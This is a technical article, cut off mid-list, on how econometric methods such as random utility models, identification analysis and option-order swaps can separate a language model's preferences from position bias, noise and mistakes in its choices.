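# Estimating the preferences of language models: how econometric methods separate preference from error

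## How a language model's choices become data about preferences

Language models are programs that continue text, but people increasingly let them make choices too, such as when they negotiate for users or advise households on saving. Estimating a language model's preferences means inferring from its choices how it ranks the possible outcomes and how strongly it prefers one to another. This is difficult because the choices also reflect mistakes, chance and the layout of the question. Econometricians, the economists who fit statistical models to data, have long faced the same difficulty with human choices, and since about 2023 researchers have been applying their methods to language models.

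An example prompt in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) offers two portfolios for the year and requires the answer A or B. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Suppose a researcher gives a model this prompt 100 times and the model answers A 70 times. What can the researcher infer about the model's preferences from these answers?

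These 70 answers have several possible explanations. Most obviously, the model may prefer the safer portfolio. It could also value the two portfolios equally and lean towards whichever comes first, or answer at random six times in ten and take A in the other four. It could even rank B higher, if its lean towards the first option is strong enough to outweigh that preference.

### Preference, error and identification

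In economics, a preference is the ranking of outcomes that is assumed to drive choices. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) requires this ranking to be complete, meaning that any two outcomes can be ranked (ties count), and transitive, meaning that if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z. A utility function expresses the ranking in numbers by giving each outcome a value V, with higher values for better outcomes. Error is any part of a choice that the preference does not explain, including non-random parts such as a constant lean towards the letter A.

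Data identify a quantity if, under stated assumptions, only one value fits the choice probabilities that unlimited data would reveal. Estimation means getting close to that value with the data at hand. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) puts identification logically before estimation, and the portfolio question shows why. If a model chooses A in 70 of 100 answers, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate of choosing A runs from about 61% to 79%. With 10,000 answers at the same rate, the interval runs from 69% to 71%. But the model that favours the safe portfolio and the model that favours the first option can both choose A exactly 70% of the time, and a million more answers to the same prompt would not tell them apart.

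This matters more for language models than for people, because a model's answers are so easy to collect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who mostly work with data the world happens to supply, with reinforcement-learning researchers, who can generate as much data as they like from a simulator. Someone who studies a language model can also generate plenty of data, but still has to infer preferences from choices, as economists do.

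### From scores to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, τ is a setting called the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws the next token according to these probabilities. The sum cancels in the ratio P(A)/P(B), so the logarithm of this ratio, called the log odds of A against B, is (u_A − u_B)/τ.

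Suppose the logit of A exceeds that of B by 0.85. At a temperature of 1, the model answers A 70% of the time. The rate rises to about 85% at 0.5 and falls to about 60% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit. Greedy decoding always takes that token, so the model would answer A every time, even though the logits have not changed. A choice rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature. Buchanan and Foster used a temperature of 1, while *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) used 0.6.

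Some of the probability goes to tokens other than A and B. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, most models assigned almost none to these tokens, but the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 assigned about a quarter. Researchers can read the logits for A and B directly from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. With a closed model, they usually ask the same question many times and count the answers. For models they could only sample, Buchanan and Foster kept the valid answers and used the odds between A and B. They also turned off top-p truncation, a common setting that discards unlikely tokens before sampling, because it breaks the softmax relation between logits and probabilities.

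Repeating a question at temperature zero adds no information. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers what a model would pay for various features from its choices across many dilemmas, and treats variation between repeated answers as sampling noise. Without that noise, the random term in the paper's choice model represents unobserved differences between dilemmas. A result of "70% A" may therefore describe 100 repetitions of one question or single answers to 100 similar questions, and the error is different in each case.

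Many models now write a chain of thought before they answer, and the logits of the final answer depend on that text. If 70 chains in 100 end by recommending A, and the answer nearly always follows the recommendation, then the logits at the last step of every run show near certainty. The uncertainty is in the reasoning, so a researcher has to average over many complete runs to recover the 70%. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by requiring the model to answer immediately with a single token, which they compare to fast, associative judgement in people. This gives them a direct relation between logits and choices, but it leaves out deliberation.

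### Where the errors come from

Sampling noise is the easiest error to deal with, because it comes from the draw itself and averages out over repetitions. The other errors change the probabilities from which the program draws, so repetition gives a more exact measurement of their effect without removing it.

Position and label effects are the best documented of these. Buchanan and Foster offered each model the same portfolio as both option A and option B, and repeated this for 170 different portfolios. Because the two options were identical, a preference between portfolios could not explain a lean towards either one. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 came closest to an even split, at roughly 58 to 42, while Qwen 3 (14B), Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose the same label nearly every time. Six of the seven open-weight models leaned towards the first option.

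Position has much less effect on questions with a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to each exam question in a standard benchmark through all four positions and compared the models' accuracy. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the small model's gap to 5.1 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode was almost unaffected by position. The gaps were larger in other languages, and in Chinese GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning. The effect was probably larger for the identical portfolios because a bias towards one position decides the answer only when the content gives the model little reason to choose one option over another. Preference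 questions are often close to a tie, unlike exam questions, so a small position effect on a benchmark is weak evidence that position will not matter in a preference study.

Label bias and position bias are also distinct. *RBCorr* (2026) found that models lean moderately towards "No" in yes-no questions, and that larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer from A through D and found that some models avoid D. As the paper notes, this test cannot show whether they avoid the letter or the last position, because D is always last.

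A model may also misread the question, for example by mistaking a standard deviation for a second return, or read it correctly and calculate badly. Such errors are harder to isolate because they depend on the content of the options, just as preferences do. Abels and colleagues give an example from games in which players pay into a common pool over several rounds. A low contribution may mean that the model puts little weight on the other player's earnings, or that it looks only one round ahead.

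Finally, a model may lapse, choosing without regard to what the options are worth. Lapses are easiest to see when one option is far better than the other, because a model that only has trouble with small differences will choose correctly in those cases. To study both kinds of inconsistency, Abels and colleagues ran 100 scenarios of each game ten times and another 400 once.

### The random utility model

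Economists first modeled choice without noise. In the revealed-preference approach that Paul Samuelson founded in 1938, a buyer who takes one bundle of goods when another was cheaper reveals a preference for the first. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a well-behaved utility function can explain a set of purchases if and only if these revealed preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Psychologists such as Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959 instead treated choice as inherently probabilistic. Daniel McFadden combined the economic and psychological approaches in the 1970s, and recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) that McFadden's individuals choose deterministically, and the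 randomness reflects what the analyst does not know about them. A language model can fit either account, depending on its settings. When sampled at a positive temperature, it chooses randomly, as in Thurstone's theory. Under greedy decoding, it chooses deterministically, so any randomness in the analyst's model reflects only what the analyst does not know.

In the random utility model the chooser takes the option with the highest sum of utility and a random shock. Let option A have the total λV_A + e_A and option B the total λV_B + e_B, and write ΔV for V_A − V_B. The number λ, the precision, says how much utility counts against the shocks. McFadden's model assumes that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, under which a shock falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Fix e_A at some value x. Option A then wins if e_B is below x + λΔV, which happens with probability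 exp(−e^(−x)·e^(−λΔV)). Averaging over all values of x, with the Gumbel density e^(−x)·exp(−e^(−x)) as the weight and t = e^(−x) as a new variable, gives

P(A) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + exp(−λΔV))) dt = 1/(1 + exp(−λΔV))

This is the binary logit, in which the log odds of choosing A equal λΔV. At λ = 0, the language model is equally likely to choose either option, and as λ grows, it chooses the better option more reliably.

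Softmax has the same form. Buchanan and Foster show that adding an independent Gumbel shock, multiplied by the temperature τ, to every logit and choosing the token with the largest total reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. If the logits equal utility times a positive constant, plus a term common to all tokens, then λ is that constant divided by τ. The equivalence describes only how a token is drawn, so it would hold just as exactly for a model whose logits favored the letter A regardless of which portfolio it labeled. Whether the logits follow a stable ranking of portfolios is an empirical question, which Buchanan and Foster test separately.

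The shape of the noise also matters. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that choosing one option more than half the time does not by itself reveal a preference for it. Suppose the total for A exceeds the total for B by 1 on 70% of occasions and falls short by 4 on the other 30%. The chooser takes A 70% of the time, but the average difference is −0.5, in favour of B. This cannot happen if the noise is symmetric, and the logit assumes that the difference between the shocks is symmetric. For a language model, we know the shape of the decoding noise but not the shape of the noise that comes from misreading or from a wandering chain of thought. An impossibility theorem about irrational agents extends the problem from noise to mistakes of every kind.

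Two more parameters bring in the other errors. The position premium π is the log odds that an option gains from its place or label alone, here those of option A. The lapse rate ε is the share of choices made at random whatever the options are worth. Together they give

P(A) = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−(λΔV + π))) + ε/2

Without π, this is the rule that Abels and colleagues apply to single choices between two options. The explanations of the 70% from the opening example now look like this:

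| Explanation | λΔV | π | ε | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Indifferent, leans towards the first option | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 70% |
| Prefers B, leans towards the first option | −1.15 | 2 | 0 | 70% |
| Strongly prefers A, often answers at random | very large | 0 | 0.6 | 70% |

The third row could plausibly describe a real model. Buchanan and Foster measure utility as expected return minus a risk weight times the average squared return. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they estimate a risk weight of 0.009 and a precision of 0.039. These estimates give portfolio A a utility of about 3.9 and portfolio B about 7.1, so the model should choose A 47% of the time. Its 58-to-42 split on identical portfolios corresponds to a π of about 0.33 in favour of the first option. If that premium carries over to this pair, the model would choose A 55% of the time, and a simple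 count of its answers would wrongly suggest that it prefers A.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range of possible values for λΔV without determining its exact value. If a researcher could rule out lapses and show that π lies between 0 and 0.5, a 70% rate of choosing A would imply that λΔV lies between 0.35 and 0.85. The researcher would then know that the model prefers A but not exactly how strongly, a situation Lewbel calls set identification.

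### The scale problem

Even after removing π and ε, choices do not reveal utility differences. If λ is 2 and ΔV is 0.5, the log odds are 1 and the model chooses A 73% of the time. If λ is 0.5 and ΔV is 2, the log odds and the rate are the same. The first model has a small utility difference and little noise, while the second has a large difference and more noise, and no number of choices will distinguish them. As Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model*, data identify only the products of the scale and the weights in the utility function. The zero point is also arbitrary because, as Heiss notes, adding a constant to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. Changing the temperature does not separate λ from ΔV, because halving the temperature doubles λ whatever its original value.

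The solution is to fix a unit. Buchanan and Foster let one unit of utility equal one percentage point of expected return. Abels and colleagues make the sizes of their weights on money, equality and the environment add up to one, because the overall scale "would otherwise be confounded with decision precision". By Lewbel's criterion, such a convention is harmless as long as the quantities of interest do not depend on it. The extra return a model requires for a given amount of risk does not depend on the convention, because it is a ratio of two weights and the scale cancels. Comparisons of how strong preferences are in different models do depend on it. Gemma 4 has an estimated precision of 1.482, nearly forty times that of the small Llama. Gemma may care more about returns, or it may respond with less noise to the same concern, and the choices are compatible with both. The choices can, however,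 support the claim that Llama's risk weight is about twice Gemma's, 0.009 against 0.004.

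## Deciding which preference to estimate and what to assume about errors

The unit of utility is a matter of convention. A researcher also has to decide whose preference the choices should reveal and what kinds of mistake the chooser might make, and both decisions change the answer.

### Four possible targets

Most studies estimate the model's default preference, the one it shows when no instruction gives it a persona or tells it whom to serve. Buchanan and Foster estimate this preference for portfolios. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimate it for states of the world by asking models which of two states they would prefer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a model answering such questions faces no consequences. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the chosen one, such as converting either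 10 or 20 temperatures to Celsius.

Even the default preference is that of a character. Developers train a chatbot to answer as a helpful assistant, and a prompt can replace that character with another. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted utilities to the task choices of Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. The model's utilities under an "evil" persona correlated at −0.15 with those of the default assistant. A researcher may want to estimate such a persona's preference in its own right.

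If a model manages someone's savings, the preference to estimate is the saver's. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents that followed people's written instructions with agents that worked from a record of their choices. Participants then picked one of the two agents to decide for them, and the share who picked the better one was not significantly above 50%. Instructions are therefore an imperfect measure of what a user wants, and an agent that follows them may still choose badly for that user.

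Finally, researchers may use a model to learn about the people whose writing it imitates. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tests the "revelation conjecture" that preferences estimated from a model's choices carry statistical information about preferences estimated from people's choices. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave pairs of life stories to Americans and to GPT-5.4, prompted to act as a human, and asked which life each would prefer. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between a person and GPT-5.4 was 0.33, which could be higher partly because the model's answers are less noisy than a single person's. After separating noise from real differences between people, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identifies the majority's preference in 86 to 92% of story pairs.

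Whether an answer is an error depends on whose preference is being estimated. Suppose a model would choose the riskier portfolio B by default, while its cautious user would choose A. If the model answers A, the answer is an error when estimating the model's default preference but correct when estimating the user's. If the target is the American public's preference, the answer should be judged against what Americans would choose, regardless of the model's own ranking.

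### Planners and rewards

After choosing which preference to estimate, the researcher still has to separate it from error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that researchers cannot do this from behaviour alone. They wrote about inverse reinforcement learning, in which machines learn what people want by watching them act, but the argument applies to any agent.

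"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits an agent into a reward function R, which corresponds to utility, and a planner p, which contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The planner turns the reward into a policy, a list of what the agent would do in every situation. An observer sees only the policy and looks for a pair (p, R) that produces it. The paper's theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy.

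Suppose a model answers three portfolio questions. It chooses a safe portfolio over a risky one, the safe portfolio over a very risky one, and a 4% return over a 5% return at the same risk. Each cell below gives the rewards of the two options in the same order as the column heading.

| Explanation | Safe or risky | Safe or very risky | 5% or 4%, same risk | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The model's choice* | *safe* | *safe* | *4%* | |
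| Cautious, with one slip | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher reward, except in the last question |
| Mirror image of the cautious chooser | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Takes the lower reward, except in the last question |
| Fully rational | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Recites "safe, safe, 4%" |

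All five explanations reproduce the three answers exactly, though most readers would choose the cautious one. Asking a thousand more questions wouldn't help to choose between them, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. The explanations differ on what would be good for the model. Someone choosing on its behalf in the last question should take 5% if the model is cautious and slipped, and 4% if it is fully rational. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever such a helper does, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

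The random utility model avoids this problem only by assumption. Its choice probabilities depend on the product λΔV, which equals (−λ)(−ΔV), so a language model that prefers A and has positive precision behaves exactly like one that prefers B and has negative precision. Requiring λ to be positive excludes this second, anti-rational explanation. Requiring the position premium π to be the same in every question excludes the explanation that the language model is indifferent, with ΔV always zero and its choices depending only on π.

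### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A program that outputs a planner and reward that fit the behaviour needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to output the policy. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.

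The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations come close to this minimum, because a short program can build each one from the policy. For the rational explanation, the program assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then chooses the action with the highest reward. For an open-weight language model, the indifferent explanation is the downloaded network plus a line that sets every reward to zero. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few instructions, so the cautious explanation and its sign-reversed version are about equally simple.

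The sensible explanation is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to reproduce the behaviour and also specify which parts of it are mistakes. In people, for example, irrelevant numbers shift what buyers will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human preferences would have to include the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments. They prove their results on the degenerate pairs and the mirror image, assuming a programming language that expresses a few basic operations briefly. They also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length would still not favour the sensible explanation.

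### Ambiguity that remains with a rational planner

Suppose the researcher knows that the chooser is rational apart from logit noise. For a single choice between two outcomes, the log odds then give λΔV. When choices have later consequences, a chooser may take an option for its own sake or for where it leads, and behaviour may not show which reason applies.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity this leaves. Let P(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, T(s′|s,a) the probability that the action leads to state s′, and γ the discount factor, the weight on the next period relative to the present one. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

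R(s,a) = (1/λ) log P(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

produces the observed behaviour, with v(s) as the total value of being in state s. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the choice probabilities in each state sum to one and so supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The remaining n are free.

In a savings game, for example, the model chooses each round either to spend, which leaves it with low savings in the next round, or to save, which leaves it with high savings. Its precision is 1 and γ is 0.9. If it saves half the time, whatever its current savings, it may be indifferent to everything, with all rewards equal to zero. Or it may gain 10 in every round that it begins with high savings and lose 9 whenever it saves. The gain comes a round later, so it counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9, which exactly offsets the loss, and the model again saves half the time.

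A second environment can separate these two explanations. Suppose the researcher lowers γ to 0.5, for example by telling the model that the game is now much more likely to end after each round. An indifferent model will still save half the time. For the other model, saving now means giving up 9 for a later gain worth 5, so the log odds of saving are −4 and it saves about 2% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two environments differ enough, and the reward is assumed to be the same in both, the behaviour either identifies the reward up to an added constant or shows that no single reward fits. The second possibility lets the researcher test the assumptions.

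In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare how ambiguous different kinds of data leave the reward function. They show that a reward function can fit an agent's actions in one environment and still be of almost no use for predicting its actions in another. For example, if a gamble wins half the time, a reward of 2 for winning and 0 for losing has the same average as 0 for winning and 2 for losing, so both reward functions predict the same choice about whether to take the gamble. If the chance of winning rises to 90%, the averages become 1.8 and 0.2, and the predictions diverge.

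Direct comparisons of outcomes leave much less room for this, since a researcher can ask whether the agent prefers winning to losing. Noise in the answers even helps, because comparisons without noise show only the order of the outcomes. Under logit noise, an agent makes more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value, so the error rates show how large the differences are. Forced choices between fully described outcomes are therefore better evidence of a model's preferences than its actions are, but this advantage depends on the noise having the assumed shape.

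### What extra assumptions can achieve

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation cannot supply these assumptions. People must share many of them, because they often agree about one another's mistakes. These shared assumptions are harder to apply to language models. Wang and colleagues found that models usually took the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This could be a preference for avoiding tedium or a failure of the training that rewards helpfulness, and we cannot tell which from intuitions about human workers.

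An assumption can also be too strong. If a model takes the 4% portfolio over the 5% one in all thousand repetitions, a logit without a position premium will indicate that the model prefers lower returns, even if it was choosing by position. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive conditions for how far behaviour may depart from an assumed planner before the inferred reward becomes inaccurate.

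Another reply is to collect more varied data. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the researcher choose the environments in which to watch an agent. If the agent always behaves optimally, this removes the ambiguity that comes from seeing too few environments, and the preference is known except for harmless changes such as rescaling. It does not help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that simply lists a choice for each environment can fit the data under any preference, however many environments there are. Varied data helps when the researcher can also restrict what the variation affects, for instance by assuming that swapping two options changes the errors but not the preference.

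A researcher can also use tasks with a known goal. If the researcher instructs the model to maximize expected return at a given risk and it still takes the 4% portfolio, that choice is a mistake. With enough such cases, the researcher could infer the planner and correct the model's uninstructed choices for the same mistakes. This works only if the planner stays the same without the instruction. It might not, since an explicit goal could prompt a calculation that the model otherwise skips.

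### Reading the model's internals

The theorem concerns policies, and two agents with the same policy can work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that she will lose. Her reward in one case is the negative of her reward in the other, but both lead her to call. Reading the program in her head would show which explanation is right, provided that the variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability.

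Gilg and colleagues' study of Gemma comes close to such a reading. They fitted utilities to the model's choices between tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from the network's internal activations. The probe's prediction is a weighted sum of the activations. Its predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 for tasks on topics left out of its training. When they added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99% across the range they tested. Under the evil persona, the probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, the reverse of its ranking for the assistant.

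These results count against the idea that the model merely recites a list of answers, because a single quantity predicts choices on unfamiliar topics and controls them. But the probe cannot rule out the anti-rational explanation. If the direction measured how bad a task is for the model, and the model sought out the worst tasks, every prediction and every effect of steering would be the same. The probe's training utilities are also estimated from the model's choices, so if the model consistently misreads one kind of task, the measured preference will include that error.

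It is also unclear what the quantity represents. It could track compliance with the persona prompt, although Gilg and colleagues report that steering can make the model choose a task against that prompt. They found several unrelated directions that predict preferences, and claim only that such a direction exists, not that it is unique. On the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted choices well, but steering along it had no comparable effect. Internal evidence can therefore rule out explanations that choices alone cannot, but only if we assume which internal quantity is the reward and which way it points.

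### Is there a stable preference to find?

All these methods assume that the model has a preference to estimate. Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models develop coherent values as they become more capable. Wang and colleagues' results partly support this claim. When choosing which questions to answer, more capable models made fewer circular choices, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. Models also agreed on which kinds of question they preferred. For occupational tasks, however, the link between capability and coherence largely disappeared once the researchers excluded models with strong position biases.

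A rival view is that a language model can play many characters, each with its own values. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, placed the same choices inside different writing jobs, such as a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay. Across five models, the broad ranking of outcome categories held up, but exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. With the plain prompt, each model leaned more towards richer countries than its own average across contexts. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common preference behind the personas and found no clear sign of one.

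A third view is that many measured preferences are artefacts of how the question is asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, changed only the format of survey questions, for example by reversing the answer scale, and the measured preference often moved by more than one standard deviation of human answers. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that the choice of prompt strengthened or suppressed each preference it measured by more than chance could explain. Forcing a model to choose can also create an apparent preference where it has none, so *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed models to answer "equal" or "depends".

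Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether improving an outcome makes a model choose it more often. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, and compared each version with the same alternatives. GPT-5.4's choice rate rose or held steady through all seven versions in only 41% of cases without reasoning and in 59% with reasoning. These figures overstate the incoherence because one small dip counts as a failure. The improvement with reasoning suggests that some of the incoherence comes from the planner rather than the values.

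A model that writes a Reddit post may be role-playing, choosing as a Reddit user would. If so, the shift in its choices reflects a change in whose preferences are being estimated, not an error. Reversing an answer scale makes no such change, so any shift it causes is an artefact and must be treated as error. Results that hold under both kinds of change, such as the broad ranking of categories, are the best candidates for preferences of the model as a whole. An exchange rate between lives does not hold under them, so it describes the model only in combination with the prompt that produced it.

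| Assumption | What it helps identify | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt elicits the intended target | Whose preference the estimate describes | Change the persona or user; for imitated people, compare with human choices |
| Better options are more likely to be chosen (λ > 0) | The direction of the preference | Not testable from choices alone; tasks with a stated goal give indirect evidence |
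| Errors do not depend on what the options contain | The ranking of outcomes | Look for repeated mistakes on tasks with a stated goal |
| The noise has the logit shape | Relative sizes of utility differences | Predict choice rates for new pairs |
| Swapping or relabelling options leaves the preference unchanged | The position premium π | Not testable from the swap alone; compare estimates from several kinds of format change |
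| The reward is the same in two sufficiently different environments, with λ, γ and the transitions known | Rewards in sequential choices, up to a constant | See whether one reward fits both, then predict a third |
| The planner is the same with and without a stated goal | Corrections for systematic mistakes | Test the corrections on models trained to have known preferences |
| A particular internal quantity represents the reward | A preference signal beyond the choices | Steer it and test it on new topics and personas; this cannot fix its sign |
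| The preference is stable across contexts | One utility function for the whole model | Repeat the questions inside different tasks |

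## Varying the prompt so that errors change and preferences do not

Economists often separate two influences on behaviour by finding something that changes only one of them. Storms at sea make fish more expensive without changing how much people like it, so the drop in sales on stormy days shows how buyers respond to price. To serve as an instrument, the storm must change the price (relevance) and must not affect sales in any other way (exclusion). If storms also kept diners at home, exclusion would fail.

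An instrument here is a change to the prompt that alters a model's errors but not its preference. A researcher can easily see whether a change affects the answers, but must assume that it affected only the errors, because those answers are rarely enough to test this. Six features of a prompt are easy to vary, and they differ in how well they meet the two conditions for an instrument.

| What the researcher varies | Does it change the errors? | Could it also change the preference? |
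|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | Yes, most visibly when the model is close to indifferent | Unlikely, unless the model treats first place as a recommendation |
| Label letters | Yes, in models that favour a letter | Unlikely if the labels carry no meaning |
| Wording | Usually | Easily, because a paraphrase may describe a slightly different outcome |
| Language | Yes, by amounts that differ widely between models | Quite possibly, if the model answers as a different kind of person |
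| Temperature | Only by rescaling everything at once | No, if the model answers directly |
| Reasoning budget | Often, but not if the model leaves the budget unused | Possibly, because reasoning can bring in new considerations |

When a model answers with a single token, changing the temperature cannot separate λΔV from π, because it rescales both by the same factor. Buchanan and Foster therefore keep the temperature fixed across their questions.

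### Swapping the options

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between X and Y twice, once with X first and once with Y first. The first option is always labelled A, and π is its position premium. With ΔV as the value of X minus the value of Y, the log odds of answering A are

X first: λΔV + π

Y first: −λΔV + π

Half the difference between the two log odds is λΔV, and half their sum is π. If λΔV is 0.4 and π is 1.0, the log odds are 1.4 and 0.6, so the model mostly answers A in both orders. Half the difference is still 0.4, the true gap.

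Researchers often average the choice rates instead of the log odds. In this example, the model chooses X 80.2% of the time when X comes first and 35.4% when it comes second. The average is 57.8%, fairly close to the 59.9% that a gap of 0.4 implies without any position effect. But with a premium of 5, the rates are 99.6% and 1.0%, and their average is 50.3%. The model now looks indifferent even though its preference hasn't changed, because near 0% and 100% even a large change in log odds barely moves a choice rate.

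A large premium also makes the log-odds correction less precise. With 100 answers in each order, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.16 when the premium is 1.0 and about 0.90, more than twice the gap, when the premium is 5. With a premium of 5, the model also has a 64% chance of never choosing Y when X comes first, which makes the estimated log odds infinite. Reading the logits directly avoids both problems. A researcher who can only sample could raise the temperature from 1 to 2 and rescale the result, which cuts the standard error to about 0.54. Changing the temperature can therefore make an estimate more precise, even though it identifies nothing by itself.

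The correction removes any premium that is the same in both orders, even if it differs across pairs of options. Buchanan and Foster's regression, which uses a single constant for the first option, also requires the premium to be the same for every pair.

Swapping the options does not cancel a premium for answering A that depends on which option comes first. Suppose the model prefers X by 0.4, and the premium is 1.0 when X comes first and 2.0 when Y does, perhaps because Y has the longer description. The log odds of answering A are then 1.4 and 1.6, and half their difference is −0.1, so the researcher would conclude that the model slightly prefers Y. Repeating the swap would not reveal the mistake, because a real preference for Y of 0.1 with a constant premium of 1.5 produces the same two numbers.

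Position can also change how much each attribute counts. Suppose a model gives double weight to the return of the first portfolio but normal weight to its risk. After the correction, return counts one and a half times as much as it should and risk counts normally. The estimated weight on risk relative to return is then two-thirds of the true one, so the model looks less cautious than it is.

Since A always comes first in this design, π combines the effects of position and letter, and researchers disagree about which one dominates. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, report that Zheng and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the letters, whereas *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more on its legal questions. The swap removes both effects if they are additive in the log odds, but the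 dispute matters for other remedies, such as replacing the letters, which would leave a pure position effect in place. A researcher can separate the two effects by adding prompts in which the first option is labeled B.

Averaging log odds over two orders amounts to multiplying each option's probabilities in those orders. Park and Lee (2026) tested this kind of correction on 41 open-weight models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. They compared it with a correction that estimates a model's general preference for each letter from 5% of the questions and divides it out of the rest. Both corrections roughly halved how much accuracy changed when the correct answer moved to a different letter. But multiplying across orders also removed about a third of the cases in which the answer changed with the order, while dividing out the letter preference removed almost none.

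Some of the answers that stopped changing were wrong, so a stable choice in a preference study may also be a mistake. With only two options, stability means even less, because multiplying across both orders gives the same winner by construction.

### Choosers who ignore the frame

The swap correction depends on the logit, but Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, developed a method for analyzing people's choices that does not. They define a frame as a feature of the presentation that affects choices but not preferences, such as which option comes first or which one is the default.

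Suppose that 90% of people choose X when it comes first and 40% choose it when it comes second, and that order only ever pulls people towards the first option. Anyone who chooses X when it comes second would also choose it when it comes first, so 40% choose X consistently. By the same reasoning, the 10% who choose Y when it comes second choose Y consistently. The remaining 50% choose whichever option comes first. Among the consistent choosers, X's share is 40/(40 + 10), or 80%. The average of the two rates is 65%, because it counts half of the people who follow the order as choosing X and half as choosing Y.

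This calculation needs four assumptions:

- **Frame separability:** the frame does not change what people prefer.
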